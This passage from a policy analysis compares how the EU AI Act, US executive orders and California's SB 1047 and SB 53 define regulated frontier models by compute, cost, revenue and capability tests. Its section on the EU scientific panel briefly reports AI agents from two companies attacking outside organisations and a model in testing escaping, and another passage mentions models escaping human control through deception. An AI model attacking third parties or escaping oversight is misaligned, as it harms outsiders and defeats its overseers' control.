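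The panel can issue an alert when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for the upper tier (provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*), but it cannot designate a model itself. After an alert, the AI Office can investigate once it has informed the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Office may request documents, evaluate the model and ask for corrective measures.

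The article on designation refers only to alerts about a concrete risk, not to alerts that a model meets the conditions for the upper tier. This probably makes little practical difference, because the Commission can always act on its own initiative. The more serious difficulty for ESM3 is that both grounds for an alert apply only to general-purpose models. The panel could advise the Commission about ESM3's status, but to issue a formal alert it would have to assume that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, which is in dispute.

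A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation once six months have passed, and again six months after an unsuccessful reassessment. Under Article 52, the request must give detailed, objective reasons that have arisen since the decision. EvolutionaryScale could, for example, cite a new study showing that ESM3 gives attackers little help, or the arrival of much stronger competitors. The argument that a protein model was never general-purpose would not be a new reason, so the company would have to challenge the decision in the EU's courts to make it.

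### Designation so far

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. By late November 2026, the Commission did not appear to have published the list or announced any designation, whether for capabilities or for reach.

In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on the scientific panel's alerts during the year before the Commission gained full enforcement powers, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. The Commission appointed the panel's members only on 1 June 2026, two months before that year ended. The panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

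The panel has already influenced enforcement in other ways. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that in October 2026, following the panel's advice, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety, external testing and monitoring. The inquiry came after the companies' AI agents had attacked outside organisations. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers models still in testing, but a Commission official replied that it applies once such a model escapes and affects the EU market.

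On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. If the Commission can miss incidents at two of the best-known AI companies, it could easily overlook a specialised model whose provider has no duty to notify it.

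### Designating a model for its reach

Annex XIII also lets the Commission consider how widely people use a model. Röttger and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly. This includes someone who enters a question into a chatbot but not someone who reads an article written with its help. If indirect exposure counted, almost every internet user would be within reach of the major models.

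Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned about bias. A chatbot that slightly favours one political view may have little effect on any one person, but across millions of users it could influence public debate, even without advanced capabilities. They expect such harms to be less severe than a weapons attack, but think the harms are almost certainly occurring already.

They propose that larger providers report each month how many EU users sent more than a set number of requests to each model. For chatbots, providers would count registered accounts, or internet addresses where users don't have to register. For programming interfaces, they would count customers. A customer may run an app with a million users, so that customer would report the app's users separately. The regulator would then add up the reports for each model, accepting that it would count some people twice.

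Röttger and colleagues reject download figures because they don't show how many people use a model, and they reject surveys because most people don't know which model is behind a chatbot. They suggest treating reach as relevant only when a model has millions of users. The presumption in Annex XIII is much easier to meet because it requires only 10,000 registered business users, regardless of how often they use the model.

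The main objection is that a reach criterion would bring widely used but less capable models into a tier designed around advanced capabilities. The regulator would also need expertise in a second field. Some of the tier's duties, such as protecting a model against theft, do little about bias. Röttger and colleagues leave these policy choices open, as well as whether the Act permits compulsory monthly reports.

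Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already regulates services according to their reach. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under that law, which sets the threshold at 45 million monthly EU users, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). OpenAI had reported about 159 million for ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, though this figure does not show how many people used any particular model. OpenAI must now assess the risks ChatGPT poses to elections and fundamental rights, which covers much of what worries Röttger and colleagues and weakens the case for using the AI Act for the same purpose.

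Reach is a poor measure of the danger that Qureshi and colleagues see in ESM3. A protein model is unlikely to have millions of users, but a single capable attacker could cause serious harm. That attacker could run the open version on a private computer, and Röttger and colleagues leave this kind of use out of their count.

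## United States definitions: from dangerous capabilities to compute and revenue

American drafters first defined models by their dangerous capabilities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, covered "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly useful models that could also help someone do serious harm. The California bills that followed instead selected companies by compute, cost and revenue, and addressed catastrophic risk through the duties they placed on those companies.

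### Executive Order 14110

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) sets five conditions for a dual-use foundation model. The model is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision, has "at least tens of billions of parameters" and has a wide range of applications. It also "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit, high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The examples of such tasks resemble those of Anderljung and colleagues: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

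The phrase "could be easily modified" covers models like Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone with a copy can train to stop refusing requests. The order also disregards safeguards, so a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent meets the definition even if the released version always refuses to do so. The minimum size is harder to defend because it excludes small models, however dangerous they are. The open version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters, far below the minimum.

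In practice, who had to report to the government depended on technical conditions rather than on this definition. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to set those conditions and, until they were set, to require reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. Such a cluster would need about eleven and a half days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, or about a month at 40 per cent of its peak.

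The Commerce Department kept the general threshold of 10^26 operations in the permanent rule it proposed in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). A company planning a larger training run within six months would have had to notify the department, then answer its questions within 30 days. The rule's definitions included the capability wording, but the duty to notify depended on compute alone, so a company with a large but harmless model would still have had to notify the department. At most, it could have replied that questions about "dual-use foundation models" did not apply to it.

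The order based its reporting requirement on compute mainly because the government wanted to know about planned training, before there was a model to test. Capability tests were also immature. The order instructed the Department of Energy to develop tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and chemical threats from models, and NIST, the federal standards agency, to write guidance on red-teaming (adversarial testing). Until that guidance existed, companies were to report the relevant tests they had already run. Capability tests were therefore part of what a company reported but did not affect whether it had to report. The European Parliament had made much the same distinction a few months earlier.

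The Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all of them well-resourced technology firms, exceeded its thresholds for models and computing clusters. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). There is no public record of officials having to decide whether a particular model met the order's capability wording.

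### SB 1047: compute and cost

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 went through several definitions. An early version included the term "hazardous capability", which the state Senate Judiciary Committee described in its analysis. A model had such a capability if it could enable harms, such as a mass-casualty weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks, that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. This comparison is useful because a model that provides no more help than a web search does not make an attack easier.

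A version from May 2024, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, covered models trained with enough compute that developers could reasonably expect them to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The compute needed to meet this test would have fallen as training methods became more efficient. But no known model had reached 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, so a developer would have had to compare its planned model with a hypothetical one.

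The final bill dropped the comparison. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws, defines a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, "the cost of which exceeds one hundred million dollars". A model had to meet both the compute and cost thresholds, and the developer would estimate the cost from average cloud-computing prices at the start of training.

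The cost condition was harder to meet than the compute condition. At the 2024 prices cited by Heim and Koessler, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26. If the number of operations per dollar doubles every two years, the same sum buys about 2.9 × 10^26 in 2026 and 5.7 × 10^26 in 2028. The bill would also have raised the $100 million threshold each year for inflation. These changes would have helped smaller companies, but they would also have exempted new models as capable as earlier ones that the bill covered.

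From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figure but not the dollar figure, as the law blog Inside Global Tech explains. The agency could have raised the compute threshold to exempt more models, but lowering it to 10^25 would have had no effect, because a training run of that size cost far less than $100 million.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, he questioned whether the state should use cost and computation to decide which models to regulate, or whether it should evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Exactly a year later, California enacted SB 53, which uses the same figure of 10^26 operations.

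### SB 53: the Parliament's words with a number

SB 53 attaches much lighter duties to that figure than the vetoed bill would have, and mainly requires disclosure. The vetoed bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a covered model, undergo yearly outside audits and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53's lighter duties fit Heim and Koessler's advice to attach only light duties to a crude measure.

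The law defines a foundation model as one "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" (as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This is almost the European Parliament's 2023 wording, but it omits "at scale". A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold makes the vague wording less important. BERT may be a foundation model in California, but it is below the threshold, so the classification has no practical consequence. The wording would matter for a specialised model above the threshold, whose developer could argue that it was not designed for general output.

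A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. It must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise its risk assessments. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the law as aimed at developers of the most advanced and resource-intensive models.

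The law considers dangerous capabilities only at this stage. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack. Large developers set their own thresholds for identifying models that could pose such a risk. A company could choose lenient thresholds, but the law would still apply to it.

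SB 53 also handles models used only inside a company more clearly than the AI Act does. Its definition of a frontier developer depends on training a model, whether or not the company sells it. Large developers must give the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

### Later training and distillation

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 of 2026 are the other state laws on frontier models. The table compares the two California texts with the revoked federal order.

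| | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wording | Dual-use foundation model, with dangerous capabilities | Any AI model that meets the numbers | Foundation model in nearly the Parliament's sense |
| Compute | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological sequence data | 10^26 until an agency sets a new figure from 2027 | 10^26 |
| Cost or revenue | None | Compute cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only |
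| Later training | Unclear in the order; the proposed rule includes fine-tuning | Separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 and more than $10 million | Counts towards the total |
| Distillation | No express rule | No express rule | No express rule |
| Review | Commerce updates the conditions regularly | Agency sets the compute figures; dollar amounts follow inflation | State department recommends changes every year from 2027 |

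Pistillo and Villalobos proposed closing the order's gap on fine-tuning by counting fine-tuning that uses more than 15 per cent of a model's original compute, or about 5.7 × 10^24 operations for Llama 3.1 405B. They estimated that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant improvement of about 2 per cent in a language model's performance once it uses 14.4 per cent of the original compute. The Commerce Department's proposed rule instead included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its definition of training. But it applied the threshold to a "training run" and did not specify whether to add together several runs on the same model.

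SB 1047 would have treated a heavily fine-tuned copy of a covered model as a new covered model. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version set the threshold by compute alone, at 3 × 10^25 operations. The final text added a minimum cost of $10 million. It also included a category for "derivatives" of covered models, including copies fine-tuned with less compute, but applied the same $10 million minimum to these copies. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million to remove its safeguards was neither a new covered model nor a derivative. This was probably a drafting error, but cheap fine-tuning is one of the easiest ways to make a downloaded model dangerous.

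SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications along with that of the original training run. This works well when one company does all the training, but it is less clear how the law applies when two companies share it. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The model's total exceeds the threshold of 10^26, but the law defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use". Neither company has used that much by itself, so each could argue that it is not a frontier developer.

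Distillation is harder to address because it takes little compute. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, and later amended, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Tying a distilled model's status to its parent's is sensible, but $5 million bought about 7 × 10^24 operations at 2024 prices, far more than many distillations need.

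### Regulating the developer instead of the model

SB 53's revenue threshold is a step towards regulating companies by their size, regardless of how much compute they used to train their models. A law could go further by dropping the compute threshold and covering every company that spends more than a certain amount on AI development. This would exempt smaller companies directly, whereas a compute threshold exempts them only because training a model above it is expensive.

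It would also be less sensitive to changes in training methods. A large company that built its best model with 9 × 10^25 operations, or improved it by distillation, would still be covered. The company would know its status before training began, and a regulator could check that status against its accounts. Many of the duties, such as protecting models from theft, reporting incidents and overseeing how staff use unreleased models, concern the organisation anyway.

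Revenue and spending tests can classify the same company differently. A start-up with wealthy investors and no customers could pay for a training run of 10^26 operations. SB 53 would classify it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a risk framework. A spending test would cover this company sooner. But revenue is easier to verify because companies already report it, whereas a spending test requires rules on which salaries, chips and failed experiments count. California counts affiliates' revenue, which at least prevents a large company from avoiding the revenue threshold by moving its AI work into a subsidiary.

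The main objection is that a small developer may build a dangerous model. California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it conceded in SB 53 that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

Waiting is defensible if the largest companies reach dangerous capabilities first, because the government would learn of the danger from their reports before other companies catch up. Distillation shortens the time this takes. The assumption that the largest companies will be first is weak in biology, where a specialised company like EvolutionaryScale can lead its field without being one of them. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving foundation models trained with less compute.

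A company's size is therefore a better guide to how much regulation it can bear than to which models need examination. SB 53 uses revenue in roughly this way, to decide which companies have heavier duties. But it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it misses dangerous models trained with less compute, whether the company is small or large.

### The five test models

The table applies the numerical thresholds as if each text were in force, using the compute estimates from earlier sections.

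| Model | Executive Order 14110 | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | No | No | No |
| ESM3, largest version | Probably | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | If above 10^26 | If above 10^26 and $100 million | If above 10^26 |

Llama 3.1 405B illustrates the tenfold difference between the EU and American compute thresholds. It was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so it is presumed to have high-impact capabilities in the EU but falls well below every American threshold. Its compute would have cost about $27 million at 2024 rental prices, roughly a quarter of SB 1047's minimum. Under Executive Order 14110, it could still have met the definition of a dual-use foundation model if someone had shown that it was dangerous, but the interim thresholds would not have required a report.

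The order is the only one of the three texts that would probably cover ESM3. The largest version used about ten times the compute set by the biological threshold, which applied to "any model", so the company could not as easily have argued that a protein model is too narrow. It might still have argued that the underlying duty concerned dual-use foundation models, which must be applicable across many contexts. The Commerce Department's proposed rule did not resolve this point because the department left biological models to a separate survey. The order's threshold would not have covered the small version that anyone can download for research.

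OpenAI's revenue is far above $500 million, but Astra's status under California's SB 53 still depends on its undisclosed training compute. If training Astra took fewer than 10^26 operations, the law's duties for frontier models would not apply to it, however capable it is. Training compute would not matter under a law that regulated developers by size alone.

### A classified test of capability

In June 2026 the federal government returned to defining models by what they can do. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for a category of "covered frontier models" based on "advanced cyber capabilities". The order sets no threshold. It instructs agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process and has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify.

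Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or the government draws the criteria too narrowly.

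The White House said in August that it had completed the framework on time, but the benchmarks and the threshold are classified, according to The Next Web. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies will know the details.

Secrecy helps to keep test questions out of training data, and a company that wants a low score cannot easily aim just below an unknown pass mark. But a company also cannot determine its own status without asking the government, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat competing models alike. This is tolerable while the consequence is an optional review. If compulsory duties and fines depended on the same test, companies could reasonably object that they could not know in advance what the law covered.

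The order also covers only one kind of danger, cyber risk. ESM3 has no evident cyber capabilities, so it would not qualify even if it could help someone make a biological weapon. Astra is the most likely of the five test models to qualify, though the public cannot confirm that it does.

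## Keeping the threshold current: the power to amend it and the alternatives

The negotiators who settled on 10^25 FLOP in December 2023 expected the figure to become outdated and gave the Commission the power to change it. Article 51(3), in the wording on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts that amend the thresholds and "supplement benchmarks and indicators" as the technology develops. Article 52(4) lets it specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII, which it uses to designate models. Three years after the political agreement, the Commission appears to have used neither power.

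### What the Commission can change by itself

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a law to delegate only changes to its non-essential elements. The Parliament and the Council must decide the essential elements themselves, which, according to the EU's Court of Justice, include choices that require weighing conflicting interests. Moving the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP or adding a benchmark is almost certainly permissible, because Article 51(3) expressly provides for both.

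Other changes would need a new law. If ESM3 is not a general-purpose model, the Commission cannot bring it into the upper tier by delegated act, because it may not amend the definitions in Article 3 that way. It also cannot use a delegated act to lighten the duties of a provider whose model exceeds the threshold but does badly in tests, because those duties are in Article 55, which it may not amend that way either.

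Article 97 contains the list and sets the procedure. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the July 2026 amending regulation, gives the article's current wording. After the Commission adopts a delegated act, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The act takes effect only if neither objects. Under the Treaty, an objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, so a few governments can't block a new threshold.

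Either institution can also revoke the power at any time. Otherwise it lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects. The Commission must report on the delegation at least nine months before the period ends, or by about November 2028. Until then, Article 97 does not require the Commission to justify leaving the threshold unchanged.

The objection period is short by the standards of EU law but long given the pace of AI development. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it grows by about half in three months and more than doubles in six. A threshold that was accurate when the Commission adopted it could be noticeably out of date by the time it applied.

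### The dispute over raising 10^25

In a paper of 20 January 2025, the French government asked the Commission to update the threshold, criteria and indicators by 2 August, when providers' duties took effect (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). The paper also called for a "legislative pause" in the EU. The two requests are compatible because the Commission can update the threshold by delegated act, which needs no new legislative procedure.

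*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission from 2025, proposed raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, ideally by the same August deadline. It argued that 10^25 covered models less capable than legislators had intended. It called capability evaluations the best measure, but conceded that relying fully on benchmarks would leave companies without legal certainty, because benchmarks saturate quickly and there is no standard way to run them.

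The independent experts who had helped draft the risk-related parts of the Code of Practice also wanted a higher threshold. According to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025), they asked for it on 10 July 2025, the day the Code appeared, along with a dramatic increase in the AI Office's staff. Support for a higher threshold therefore did not come only from companies hoping to avoid duties.

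Commercial interests played a part. France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on their own firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. Providers can already contest their status under Article 52, so these experts presumably wanted a clearer or quicker procedure.

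EU officials accepted much of this criticism. One, quoted by Pinsent Masons, said that developers had probably trained large numbers of models above the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that less compute could produce frontier capabilities. Agreeing that the figure was out of date did not settle what should replace it, because the growing number of models is a reason to raise the threshold, while DeepSeek's success is a reason to lower it or measure something else.

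The Commission planned to brief the member states on its approach at an AI Board meeting on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of EU digital rules, which led to a proposal to amend the AI Act that November. In the same month, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, went further than the critics who wanted a higher threshold. They urged the AI Office to reconsider the role of compute thresholds in both tiers, and doubted whether compute is a sufficient or even a necessary criterion for estimating risk. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported the project, though the paper presents its views as the authors' own.

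LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note from early February 2026 kept the compute review among the year's priorities but "de-prioritised" work on the systemic-risk criteria, presumably those in Annex XIII. It was uncertain whether this ruled out new criteria in 2026. The two tasks would be better done together, because a higher threshold leaves more models to designation, which depends on criteria that specify neither a test nor weights. Raising the threshold without improving those criteria would make the classification of these models less predictable.

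Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold. He expected tens of models to exceed it in the following months.

The Parliament and the Council could have changed the figure themselves when they amended the Act that summer, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 left Articles 51 and 52 and Annex XIII as they were, and changed Article 97 only to add two unrelated powers. The legislators were focused on other problems. Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the Parliament's final position, whose recitals emphasise delays to technical standards and national authorities for high-risk systems. One amendment may help indirectly by requiring that the AI Office receive "adequate resources", but this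 is subject to the normal budget procedure, so it guarantees no particular sum.

The 2023 figure was therefore still in force in August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began and the AI Office questioned developers of some of the most advanced models about safety and security, according to Mondaq. No delegated act on the threshold appears to have followed by December. The European Parliament's timeline for the Act, updated on 21 October, lists milestones up to August 2028 but no such delegated act. This is weak evidence about the Commission's plans, because the timeline covers dates fixed by law and the Act sets no date for amending the threshold.

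The Commission's delay is partly excusable. Under Recital 111, the AI Office should consult scientists and others, and the scientific panel has existed only since June 2026. The standard in the recital, as reproduced on euaiact.com, is also demanding, because thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Training compute alone hardly meets that standard, whether the threshold is 10^25 or 10^26. That is a reason to add benchmarks, but the Commission hasn't done that either.

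### Two thresholds over three years

Under Article 51(3), updating the threshold could mean raising or lowering it, though much of the dispute assumes it means raising it. The article gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of developments that may require an amendment. More efficient hardware lets developers buy more operations for the same money, so a threshold meant for the largest training runs has to rise. A threshold meant to catch a particular level of capability has to fall as algorithms improve, because developers can reach that level with fewer operations.

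Suppose both kinds of threshold start at 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. The largest training runs grow fivefold a year, and efficiency improves threefold a year, so a given capability needs a third as much compute as the year before.

| Date | Threshold that follows the largest runs (FLOP) | Threshold that catches a fixed capability (FLOP) | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
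| December 2024 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 225 |
| December 2026 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3,375 |

After three years, the rising threshold is 125 times its original value and the falling one is 1/27 of it. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have exceeded the rising threshold on its release in mid-2024 but fallen below it by the end of that year. The distilled DeepSeek model, at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP including the training of the original Qwen model, would have been far below the rising threshold in early 2025 but slightly above the falling one.

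The Act's definition compares models with the most advanced ones, which supports a rising threshold. A falling threshold would suit a law that defined models by a fixed level of danger.

Even under the Act's relative definition, better algorithms can be a reason to lower the threshold if the leading developers use them to train their best models with less compute, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5.

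A falling threshold also creates problems. At the assumed rate, it would drop below 10^23 FLOP in early 2028. The Commission's indicator for general-purpose models uses that figure, so every model that met the indicator would then be presumed to belong in the upper tier. The threshold would also cover older models that were trained with less efficient methods and never had the capability in question. The law could avoid covering these older models by applying each year's threshold only to models whose training began that year.

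The example also shows that a single increase would achieve little. At fivefold annual growth, raising the threshold tenfold offsets only about 17 months of growth. A threshold that followed the largest runs from December 2023 would have passed 10^26 in May 2025, three months before the deadline proposed for that figure in the industry submission. The Commission would have needed to start work on the next increase immediately.

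Both rates are uncertain. Outside estimates put the growth of training compute at four- to fivefold a year. Over three years, the rising threshold would increase 64-fold at fourfold annual growth and 125-fold at fivefold growth. These estimates depend partly on guesses about training runs that developers have not disclosed. Growth may also slow if developers run short of chips, electricity or money.

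The threefold rate for efficiency is even less certain, because researchers have to decide what counts as the same capability, and the answer varies with the benchmark and with how much the developer improved the model after pre-training. If efficiency only doubles each year, the threshold for a fixed capability falls eightfold in three years, to about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but if it improves fivefold each year, the threshold falls 125-fold, to 8 × 10^22 FLOP. A regulator can be fairly confident that the two thresholds move apart, but not about how far.

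### Designs that would last longer

The main proposals for keeping a definition current differ in how precisely they identify the intended models, how well a company can predict before training whether its model will be covered, and how much they cost to run.

| Design | Precision | Predictability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexed threshold | Good while the formula matches actual growth | High, since anyone can calculate future figures | Low |
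| Threshold relative to the leading models | Close to the Act's definition, but still based on compute | Poor unless the authority publishes a figure in advance | Moderate, because it needs reliable data on competitors |
| Compute filter followed by tests | Potentially the best | High for the filter, lower for the test results | High |
| Fixed review dates | Depends on what the reviewer decides | The date is known but the outcome is not | Low |
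| Numbers in annexes | No direct effect | Depends on how often the numbers change | Very low |

**Indexed thresholds.** A law could raise the compute threshold by a formula, much as SB 1047 would have raised its dollar amounts with inflation. If the threshold quadrupled every January, a company planning a training run for 2028 could calculate that year's threshold today. But the formula could use the wrong rate. If it assumed that the compute used in the largest runs would grow fivefold a year, and it actually grew threefold, the threshold would be almost five times too high after three years.

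Governments have official statistics for inflation but not for training compute. The Commission is well placed to produce them because providers above the threshold must report their estimated compute to it. It is less clear that the Commission could introduce a formula by delegated act. The Parliament and the Council could object to the formula once but not to the figures it later produced, and they might see this as a way around Article 97. A delegated act that listed a separate figure for each of the next three years would avoid this problem, because both institutions would see every figure before it applied.

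The authority could set the threshold at a fraction of the compute used to train the most advanced models. The result depends heavily on which models it uses as the reference. Suppose one company trains a model with 10^27 operations and its five closest rivals use 10^26 each. A threshold at one-tenth of the largest run is 10^26, and none of the five rivals exceeds it, even if their models are nearly as good. A threshold at one-tenth of the fifth-largest run is 10^25, which covers all six.

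Using the largest run would also endanger trade secrets, since anyone could multiply the published threshold by ten to find out how much compute the leader had used. An average over several companies would reveal less. Companies can't calculate such a threshold themselves because they don't know their rivals' figures, so the authority would have to publish it in advance and keep it fixed, perhaps for a year at a time.

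Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as an initial filter, followed by tests. This removes much of the conflict between raising the threshold and lowering it. The filter can stay low enough to catch efficiently trained models because exceeding it leads only to notification and testing. The Commission could supply the benchmarks under Article 51(3), but the legislators would have to amend the Act to make the more expensive duties depend on the results.

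The tests cost little to run compared with training. The most expensive of GPT-6 Astra's reported runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $50,000, less than 1 per cent of the roughly $7 million that 10^25 operations cost in 2024. Paying expert staff to choose the tests, check the results and deal with disputes costs more than running them.

Agreeing on official methods can also take years. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 to write standards for high-risk AI systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared in October 2026. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. A testing scheme would therefore probably have to start with methods that the AI Office chose itself and could revise quickly.

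The industry submission would make capability tests an optional alternative to the compute threshold. Providers with models above the threshold would use the tests when their models scored low, and providers with models below it would have no reason to use them. The option could therefore only shrink the upper tier. A compulsory test for every model above a low filter could move models into the tier as well as out of it.

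The same submission shows how the details of a test can weaken it. A draft of the Code of Practice exempted a modified version of an already assessed model from a new safety assessment if, among other conditions, it scored no higher than the original on any leading benchmark of general capability. The submission would require this in only a majority of the relevant categories, of which it suggests six. A modified model could then outscore the original in autonomy and software engineering, both of which matter for cyberattacks, and still meet the condition.

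Recital 111 suggests another refinement, which is to consider how a provider will release a model. The Commission could raise the general threshold to 10^26 FLOP but keep 10^25 for models that anyone can download, since their developers cannot recall them if a danger emerges later. This would keep models like Llama 3.1 405B in the upper tier while leaving out online services with similar capabilities. It would also put more of the burden on companies that publish their models, including some of the European firms that France and Germany want to help.

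**Fixed review dates.** The Act requires the Commission to assess every year whether the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses need amending, but it sets no fixed date for reviewing the compute threshold. In 2026 the legislators expanded the list of prohibited practices to include AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, and the recitals to the amendment mention the duty to keep the list under review. But the rapid spread of such systems was probably a stronger motive than the review duty.

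A deadline also gives others something to enforce. In 2015, in a case brought by Sweden, the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken EU law by missing a deadline for a delegated act on hormone-disrupting chemicals. A government that sued over the compute threshold would have a harder task. Article 51(3) requires amendments only "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art", so the government would first have to prove that an amendment was necessary.

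With only a review date, the Commission could still conclude each time that no change was needed. Legislators could instead have the threshold change automatically on a fixed date unless the Commission decided otherwise and published its reasons, so that it could no longer keep an outdated figure in force by doing nothing.

Moving the 10^25 figure from the body of Article 51 to an annex would change little. Drafters often put technical figures in annexes so that officials can revise them without reopening the main text, but the Commission can already amend this one. The figure of 10,000 business users in Annex XIII is no easier to change, since amending either figure depends on delegated powers and is subject to the same right to object.

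Numbers set outside the law can change much faster. Technology's Legal Edge points out that the Commission has already changed the compute figure for general-purpose models in its guidelines. The tenfold increase from the draft took about three months, and neither the Parliament nor the Council had a chance to object. The Commission could revise the figure just as quickly when training methods change, but the guidelines are not binding.
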